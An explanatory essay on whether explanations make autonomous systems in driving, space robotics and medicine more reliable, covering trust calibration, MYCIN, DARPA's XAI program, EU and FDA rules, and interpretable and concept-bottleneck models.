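# Explainability and the reliability of autonomous systems in robotics, driving and healthcare

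## How autonomous systems decide and how reliability is measured

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses actions or recommendations with little or no human input at the moment of decision. Self-driving cars, planetary rovers and diagnostic software are all examples, though they vary widely in how much they do alone. Most current systems depend on machine learning. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs match known examples, so engineers don't have to write rules for recognizing a pedestrian or a tumor. The resulting model often performs well but is hard to interpret, even for the people who built it. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain, in a way people can use, why such a model produced a particular output.

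Many engineers, regulators and researchers expect autonomous systems to become more reliable if they come with explanations of their decisions. A person who sees the reasons for a decision might notice that it is wrong, and an engineer might find the fault that caused it. Other researchers prefer to build models simple enough to understand directly, and some would test how well a system performs instead of explaining it. Judging between these approaches requires knowing roughly how the systems reach decisions and what would count as evidence that reliability has improved.

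### From sensors to action

Autonomous systems usually divide their work into perception, planning and action. A perception module turns sensor data or medical images into a description, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "pneumonia likely". A planning module uses that description to choose what to do, such as which route or trajectory to follow or what drug dose to give. The machine then acts, or a person acts on its advice. The operator is the person who supervises the system while it works and can accept, override or correct it.

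Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, follows this sequence, though some stages overlap. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data into objects and their attributes. A vision-language model, trained on both images and text, runs alongside it to handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Another component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories.

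On January 12, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came upon a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Waymo classes the system as Level 4, meaning that no driver has to take over within set areas and conditions, so the agent became involved through the car's question. The car had been right to stop, and the agent's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, and in November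 2026 the federal road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported.

Engineers have to correct a Mars rover's route before they send it, because a signal lag of 20 minutes, the figure given in Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*, rules out correction in the moment. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, Claude used the same images and data as human planners to set waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* recounts that engineers gave Claude what they had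 learned from years of driving, and that Claude then wrote the commands in a language made for Mars rovers. Before transmission, the engineers ran every route through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, Research & Development World reports. On Mars, the rover perceived and planned again, building a height map of the terrain and weighing possible paths across it.

Most of the healthcare systems that researchers have studied give advice rather than act. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe the usual arrangement in high-stakes fields, where the software offers a diagnosis or prognosis and the clinician, who may override it, chooses the treatment and is responsible for it. Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, built a mock-up of such a tool for screening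 prescriptions. It uses patient records instead of sensor data and recommends confirming or rejecting the prescription, and a doctor or pharmacist decides. That person can therefore stop any error the tool makes before it reaches a patient, if they recognize it.

These differences in timing affect what an explanation could do. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, point out that users of decision support judge each case, whereas users who delegate a task such as driving judge the system as a whole. A pharmacist can use the reasons behind a single recommendation, but for a passenger in an autonomous car, the car's track record is mostly what's useful.

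### What counts as an explanation

In this field, an explanation is any account, in words, pictures or numbers, of why a system produced an output or how it produces outputs in general. An interpretable model is one whose actual decision steps a person can read and follow. For example, MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, worked from hand-written rules and could list the ones that had led to a diagnosis. When a model was not built to be understood, engineers use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation. They may fit a simpler model that imitates the original near one case, or draw a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the output.

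Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision ("rejected because of the patient's kidney function"), and a global one covers the whole model ("these are the factors it weighs, in this order"). Naiseh and colleagues tested both kinds, along with similar past examples, confidence scores and counterfactuals, which state what change in the input would have changed the output. One clinician found a counterfactual about the patient's age useless because clinicians cannot change it. Across 160 decisions, the 16 clinicians applied the explanation properly in 46% and skipped or misapplied it in the rest. One doubted that explanations would be practical in everyday work, where staff are "too busy to validate each decision with an explanation".

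The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. A faithful explanation reports what produced the decision, while a plausible one sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. One image-recognition system from 2017 had learned to identify horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them. An explanation that pointed to the mane and legs would have been plausible but false. From a faithful explanation, which would have pointed to the tag, an engineer could have learned that the system would fail on untagged horse pictures. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that a right output can come with a wrong explanation. A wrong output can also come with a right explanation. It is hard for readers to tell whether an explanation is faithful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes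 earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often a system, alone or together with its operator, reaches the correct and safe outcome. Waymo measures the system alone when it reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million driverless miles. For a tool that advises clinicians, the reliability of the tool and clinician together matters more, because the clinician decides what care the patient receives.

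The standard account of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, seen in whether the person accepts or overrides the system's output. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. Confidence, meaning how sure a person feels that a decision is right, is separate from trust. An operator who is very confident in their own judgment may override a system they trust.

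Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. They describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Overtrust corresponds to overreliance, which is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and distrust to underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. One common source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself.

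Trust in a system needs more than calibration on average. Lee and See describe two further properties: resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. An operator who has 90% confidence in every output of a system that is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which outputs to reject. To prevent errors during operation, explanations have to help the operator identify those outputs.

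Explanations may also just raise trust. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Explanations supply process information, and operators tend to trust automation that they can understand and that seems capable of the task. A plausible explanation can create this impression even if it misrepresents how the system works.

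A questionnaire on trust cannot show a gain in reliability. Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings alongside behavioral measures, but such ratings predict behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Lee and See cite an older result in which, surprisingly, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected more of its failures under constant reliability (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%).

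Ratings can also change when the system does not. Honeycutt and colleagues had participants correct a simulated object detector whose accuracy stayed constant, and participants thought it was getting worse. When the researchers ran a similar exercise on sorting texts by topic, participants thought the system was improving when it was not. Even if a rating predicted behavior perfectly, it would show only how often people follow the system, and following it helps only when it is right.

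### One hundred cases

An average can leave out a lot. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and each decision has only two options, so every override reverses the outcome. If an operator working without explanations accepts 85 of the 90 right outputs and rejects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, 89 outcomes are correct, one fewer than the system would have reached alone.

With a persuasive explanation, which makes every output look better supported, the operator accepts 88 of the right outputs and rejects only 1 of the wrong ones. With a discriminating explanation, which makes the wrong outputs look wrong, the operator still accepts 85 of the right outputs, and rejections of wrong ones rise to 8.

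| | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Machine errors let through | Correct outcomes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85 | 4 | 6 | 89 |
| Persuasive explanation | 88 | 1 | 9 | 89 |
| Discriminating explanation | 85 | 8 | 2 | 93 |

Schoeffer and colleagues express final accuracy generally as the share of all cases in which the operator accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one. This equals the system's own accuracy, minus the share of cases in which the operator rejects a right output, plus the share in which the operator rejects a wrong one. In the example, that is 90 − 5 + 4 without explanations, 90 − 2 + 1 with the persuasive explanation and 90 − 5 + 8 with the discriminating one. The operator therefore improves accuracy only when justified overrides outnumber unjustified ones.

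The persuasive explanation led to three fewer needless overrides and three more accepted errors, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy would conclude that it had done nothing. But the two rarely matter equally, since a needless override may cause a delay or a second look at a chart, while an accepted error may mean that the car passes the school bus. An experimenter who recorded only how often the operator agreed with the system would see a rise from 91 cases to 97 and might report that people had come to accept the technology. If the explanation persuaded the operator to accept everything, accuracy would rise from 89 to 90, even though all ten errors would get through and the operator would contribute nothing.

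### The comparison a fair test needs

A fair experiment compares people using the same system with and without explanations, on the same kinds of cases, and scores them separately on the outputs that were right and the outputs that were wrong. If the system changes too, it is hard to tell whether the explanations made a difference. For example, if a hospital replaces an opaque model with an interpretable one and outcomes improve, the improvement may have come entirely from the new model being more accurate, not from people being able to read its steps.

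In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured separately how explanations affect people's responses to right and wrong AI advice, although they tested laypeople judging used-car prices. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw advice from the same AI model, which the researchers had arranged to be right on exactly 75% of listings, with three independent automotive experts setting the correct answers. Half the participants, chosen at random, also got a written explanation. They accepted right advice more often than the other half (74.6% against 69.9%) and rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% against 40.0%), though theatter difference could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy was about 2.9 percentage points higher because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right,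 although that figure alone could suggest that the explanations had improved their judgment.

The researchers also varied whether participants saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Showing these verdicts came even closer to the persuasive case, as acceptance of right advice rose from 69.8% to 74.7% and rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants' accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the versions of the display, below the 75% that the AI achieved alone. This is a reason to report the AI's own accuracy as well, since people who are given explanations can do better than those given unexplained advice and still be less accurate than the AI alone.

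Researchers disagree about when participants should see the AI's advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone and then saw the AI's answer, which lets researchers distinguish people the AI influenced from those who already agreed with it. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real settings include no such first decision. For example, a driver supervising a moving car doesn't make one.

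Measuring how well people catch a system's errors requires enough errors to test them on. Each participant in the used-car study saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the estimate of how explanations affected error-catching is much rougher than the overall accuracy figure. The problem is worse with more reliable systems. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, a random sample of 16 will contain no errors about 85% of the time. Researchers can include more errors than the system would normally make, as Mishra and colleagues did, but this changes the behavior they want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-relied on less reliable automation. An operator who catches one error in four in the laboratory may catch fewer at work, after months of seeing the system make almost no errors.

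## The case for explaining decisions to operators and engineers

One argument for explaining a system's decisions is that explanations help operators catch wrong outputs. Another is that they help engineers find the faults that caused those outputs. The two arguments rest on different premises, so either could fail while the other holds, though people often conflate them.

### The operator argument

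The best-known statement of this view comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) wrote that explainable AI "will be essential if users are to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI partners. A user with good explanations should know when the system will succeed, when it will fail and why it erred. According to *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms*, the long-term success of machine learning in medicine depends on whether doctors and patients can understand and explain its predictions, especially in complicated cases with serious consequences.

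As an argument about reliability, this needs three premises:

- The operator knows something relevant that the system does not.
- An explanation exposes a mismatch between what the system used and what the operator knows.
- The operator has the time and the authority to act on the mismatch.

Suppose a tool recommends confirming a prescription and gives the patient's normal kidney function as a main reason. The pharmacist has just seen a blood test, not yet in the record, showing that the kidneys are failing. The test contradicts the stated reason, so the pharmacist rejects the recommendation. Without that reason, the pharmacist would have had no particular cause to think about the patient's kidneys.

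In a hospital, the operator probably has more information than the system, since a clinician can examine the patient and ask questions. This is less certain in other settings. In the Austin school-bus case, the remote agent had the authority to decide, but the agent's assessment of the scene was less accurate than the car's.

The explanation helps mainly by letting the pharmacist see the mismatch. If the tool had relied on the outdated kidney result but cited only the patient's age and weight, the pharmacist would have seen no mismatch. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, at least about the factor that matters, and the pharmacist has to read it and notice the problem.

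Explanations can help operators even when a machine acts too fast for anyone to read them during operation. Gunning and Aha describe an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on a series of missions. The system explains its behavior in a review after each mission, and the operator uses the review to decide which tasks to delegate next. The explanation improves the operator's decision about whether to use the system at all.

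### The engineer argument

A model can score well on a test for the wrong reason. Engineers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection as its training data, so an accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. The system that identified horses by a copyright tag would score well on any test pictures that also carried the tag. If an explanation highlighted the tag, engineers could remove it from the pictures and retrain the model before deployment.

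In some ways, an explanation for an engineer can meet a lower standard than one for an operator. An engineer has days instead of seconds and can test the explanation, for example by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car to see whether the model classifies it as a horse. One repair also prevents every later error of the same kind, whereas an operator has to catch each error as it happens.

But the engineer must recognize a wrong reason as wrong, and for a chest X-ray that may take a radiologist. An engineer who reads explanations for a few hundred cases may also miss a fault that appears only in rare ones. An unfaithful explanation can also hide the fault, because someone who sees the horse's mane and legs marked as the basis for the classification has little reason to keep looking.

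### MYCIN's explanations

Both arguments go back to the 1970s. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's history, recounts that the program's first explanation feature was a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who was developing MYCIN, added a command that displayed the rule under consideration as Lisp code. The group then realized that an English version would give physicians a partial justification for the program's questions.

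In a 1973 essay, G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, who had worked on a program for diagnosing acute kidney failure, wanted such a program to lay out its facts and deductions for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary". In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), Scott, Clancey and colleagues also made the case for engineers, arguing that an expert who checks the program's reasoning may discover rules that need refining or adding.

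By then a physician could type WHY or HOW during a consultation. In an example from Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then lists three facts already established, among them a negative Gram stain and a rod shape, and prints the rule it is applying. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the broader goal of identifying the organism. HOW shows the rules or answers behind an established fact. For the Gram stain, it shows that the physician supplied the result.

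These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since the program translated into English the same rules that it applied. But a rule linked findings to a conclusion without giving the biology that justified the link, so a physician who did not already know the reason could not judge whether the rule was sound. The group found this especially limiting for teaching.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) asked 146 physicians to rate the importance of 15 things a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis second to last, at −0.45. They may have expected to catch the program's mistakes themselves, but the survey did not test whether explanations would help them do so. More than half of the respondents (85) had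 also signed up for a course on medical computing. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN never entered routine patient care, so the value of its explanations was never tested there.

The MYCIN group gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two concern trust. The group expected that physicians who found the program's reasoning sensible in a few test cases would be more willing to trust it in new ones. This can improve outcomes if a good tool would otherwise go unused. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly on the ground that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one. But acceptance raises reliance on every output, including the wrong ones, so it does not support the operator argument.

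### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA set out to produce something like MYCIN's explanations for trained neural networks, which have no list of rules to print. It conceived its Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* states that the program aimed to create models that are easier to explain but still predict well, and to enable users to understand, appropriately trust and manage them.

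Eleven teams built the systems. Gunning and Aha sort their methods into three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn features people can recognize, training interpretable models, and fitting a simpler model to the inputs and outputs of an opaque one. Another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The test problems came from intelligence analysis, where an analyst judges recommendations one at a time, and from simulated autonomous missions.

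DARPA also broke the operator argument into steps that researchers could test separately. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) says that an explanation should improve the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works. A better mental model should improve performance, and both should lead to appropriate trust. The plan was to test the same system with full, partial and no explanations, and to compare it with a standard system that could not explain itself. The last comparison matters because a team might have made its model less accurate to make it explainable.

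*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide presentation by DARPA's Matt Turek, summarizes user studies with 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. If those last two findings hold up, they strongly support explaining decisions to operators. However, the slides give no figures for how much more often people rejected wrong outputs, so it's hard to tell how large the benefit was.

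In one study from the slides, radiologists saw an algorithm's assessment of whether a scan showed a collapsed lung, explained through similar examples from its training data. They were better at predicting the algorithm's output than at telling whether the patient had the condition. They had a good mental model of the algorithm, but that helps a patient only if the radiologist can also tell when the algorithm is wrong.

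Explanation algorithms can help engineers even when no one reads the explanations. A team at Berkeley used them to compare the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence it had relied on in training. Using this comparison to correct decisions raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, concludes that DARPA aimed to help end users, but the methods have mostly helped developers with debugging and serve neither group well. The criticism about end users is consistent with the used-car experiment, since explanations in studies of language models led people to rely more on both right and wrong answers.

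### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act aims both to inform operators and to protect the people affected by decisions. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but Article 13 does not require an explanation of every output.

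Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system during use be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage, but not diagnostic tools that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

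Self-driving cars mostly fall outside all three articles because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. The European Commission only has to take requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products or their safety components. Lawmakers postponed the articles because they wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

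How the postponement affects Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter, which had a start date of August 2, 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes the postponement as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. The right may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

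Article 13 will help only if someone at the hospital reads the instructions and puts them into practice. Article 14 relies on the stronger assumption that people who know about automation bias can resist it while working at normal speed. Under Article 86, a patient receives the explanation after the decision, so it may help them contest an error but will rarely prevent one.

### The FDA's test of independent review

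In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. A 2016 law removed some of this software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, summarizes the fourth as requiring that the software be intended to let a healthcare professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and not rely primarily on them, when diagnosing or treating a patient. Software that fails any criterion can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Another criterion excludes software that analyzes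 medical images, so software that reads X-rays is a device no matter how well it explains its results. The exemption is more relevant to tools that work from patient records, such as a prescription checker.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the clinician should see relevant information about the particular patient, including what is unknown. Much of this describes the tool in general. A clinician could learn from it, for example, that the developer never tested the tool on children, but still not know which finding led to a given recommendation.

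When the FDA judges whether clinicians can independently review the basis of a software recommendation, it considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, the National Law Review reports. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and clinicians who can review that basis may not do so. In the prescription-screening study, clinicians applied the explanation properly in fewer than half of their decisions.

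### Premises that experiments can test

Researchers can test whether operators know something the system does not by having each decide the same cases separately. If both fail on the same cases, an explanation can do little to help operators correct the system. Researchers can test whether explanations expose mismatches by comparing how many wrong outputs people reject with and without them. Varying the time limit would show how quickly any benefit disappears as operators get less time. Operators' authority depends mostly on law and job design, though observers can record how often they use it.

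Researchers can test whether explanations help engineers find faults by planting a known fault in a model, giving explanations to only some of the engineers, and comparing how many in each group find it. To check whether an explanation is faithful, they need a separate test on the model, such as changing the feature that the explanation names and seeing whether the output changes.

Experiments cannot test every reason for wanting explanations. The MYCIN group held that physicians must understand the advice they follow because they "have a moral and legal responsibility for the consequences of their actions". Patients can make a similar case for being told why a hospital refused them treatment. Both arguments could hold even if explanations never prevented an error, but they would then be about responsibility and fairness rather than reliability.

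## The case for models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that engineers should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. But an imperfect imitation gives some wrong explanations, and the user can't tell which ones they are. For example, an imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%.

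An explanation could match every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a second model built to imitate the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well using a rule about race, even though the first model never used race.

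This argument rules out a simple explanation that is right about everything a model does, but people often need less than that. The statement "Without the copyright tag, the output would no longer be 'horse'" can be entirely true of an opaque classifier without reproducing the whole classifier. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* makes the more cautious claim that the imitation is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown, so individual explanations can still be tested against the model. Rudin herself accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed one network that was picking up the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicated the type of X-ray machine.

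### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of people finding a fault by reading a model comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a program that learned readable rules from the data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

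Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what similar patterns remained. They chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. It was less accurate, but they could read and correct it.

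A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the fault, because those patients had received the same care. The model was right as a forecast of who dies under normal treatment. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. It computes a risk score as a sum:

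score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that gives a patient's points for one feature. The age curve, for example, runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those over 85. The last sum covers a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which the researchers display as heat maps. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability.

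Asthma also lowered the score in the new model. Because the model's terms are added together, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the score as well, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The curves could not confirm this, so someone with medical knowledge had to notice that the pattern was odd and work out its cause.

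### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. She calls the opposite view, which many engineers hold, a myth. Caruana and colleagues, whose results support her, measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

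| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison does not include neural networks, but those built in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, roughly the same margin as the additive model.

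Rudin's explanation is that limited data usually allow many different models to fit about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a simple model. That makes a simple model worth looking for, though one may not exist. She adds that reading a model can raise accuracy. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

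These models get harder to read as they get larger, and the pneumonia model has 56 terms. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of supposedly readable models, and their accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. Even a short model can mislead readers about why it made a prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that an explanation read off a decision tree can include many features that the prediction did not depend on.

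Readable models are hardest to defend when an opaque model performs better. *Stop comparing spells*, a defense of interpretable methods in medicine, gives a hypothetical example in which a readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one detects 85%. The paper argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable alternative. That may be true, but a hospital choosing today would have to weigh ten more detected arrests in every hundred against whatever staff could achieve by reading the simpler model. Reading it would do little for the arrests it missed, because staff would have no alarm to examine.

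### Concept bottlenecks for images

A radiologist can't interpret a single pixel, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin points instead to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities. She reports that these are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. A person can see which parts matched, though not necessarily why the network scored them as similar.

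A concept bottleneck model bases its output on named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. One network, g, scores the image on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another, f, computes the grade from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(image)). If the model detects a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as an artifact in the image, she can correct that score and rerun f, which may lower the grade.

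On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for a standard network. Correcting just two concepts cut the error to about 0.3, but the researchers simulated these corrections by copying in the labels that came with the data, rather than having a radiologist make them. On a harder task, identifying 200 species of bird, the best bottleneck model was wrong on 19.9% of pictures and the standard network on 17.5%.

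The bottleneck models made fewer errors than a standard network when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues trained models on pictures in which each species always appeared against its own type of background, and then shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. Several species share a concept such as wing color, so each concept had appeared against several backgrounds during training.

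Newer results show that the benefit of correcting a model depends heavily on how accurate the person making the corrections is. In *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), models sorted pictures of cartoon robots into two types. An opaque network was right on 88%. A bottleneck model with the ideal list of concepts scored 84.5% without correction and 92.0% after perfect correction of every uncertain concept. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept only 80% of the time, it scored 88.6%, barely above the opaque network, when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, and 86.0% when the expert corrected every uncertain concept.

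### Leakage

Concept scores may also contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose a trained network scores bone spurs at 0.9 in badly damaged knees and 0.7 in mildly damaged ones. A radiologist reads both as "bone spur present", but f can use the difference to predict severity. Researchers call this leakage. It occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the output, or about another concept, than the true concept does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps it classify a person as male.

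Leakage need not lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring it directly, by estimating how much extra information the scores carry. Correcting a model's concepts can also reveal leakage. When Skirzyński and colleagues used a separate AI model to label the concepts in the training data, which is much cheaper than paying people, the bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate. Correcting every uncertain concept with the true answer reduced that to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers instead rounded the model's own scores to yes or no, which changed none of its answers about the concepts. The model had relied on the exact scores, which any correction erased, so a clinician who entered correct answers into such a model could make its output worse.

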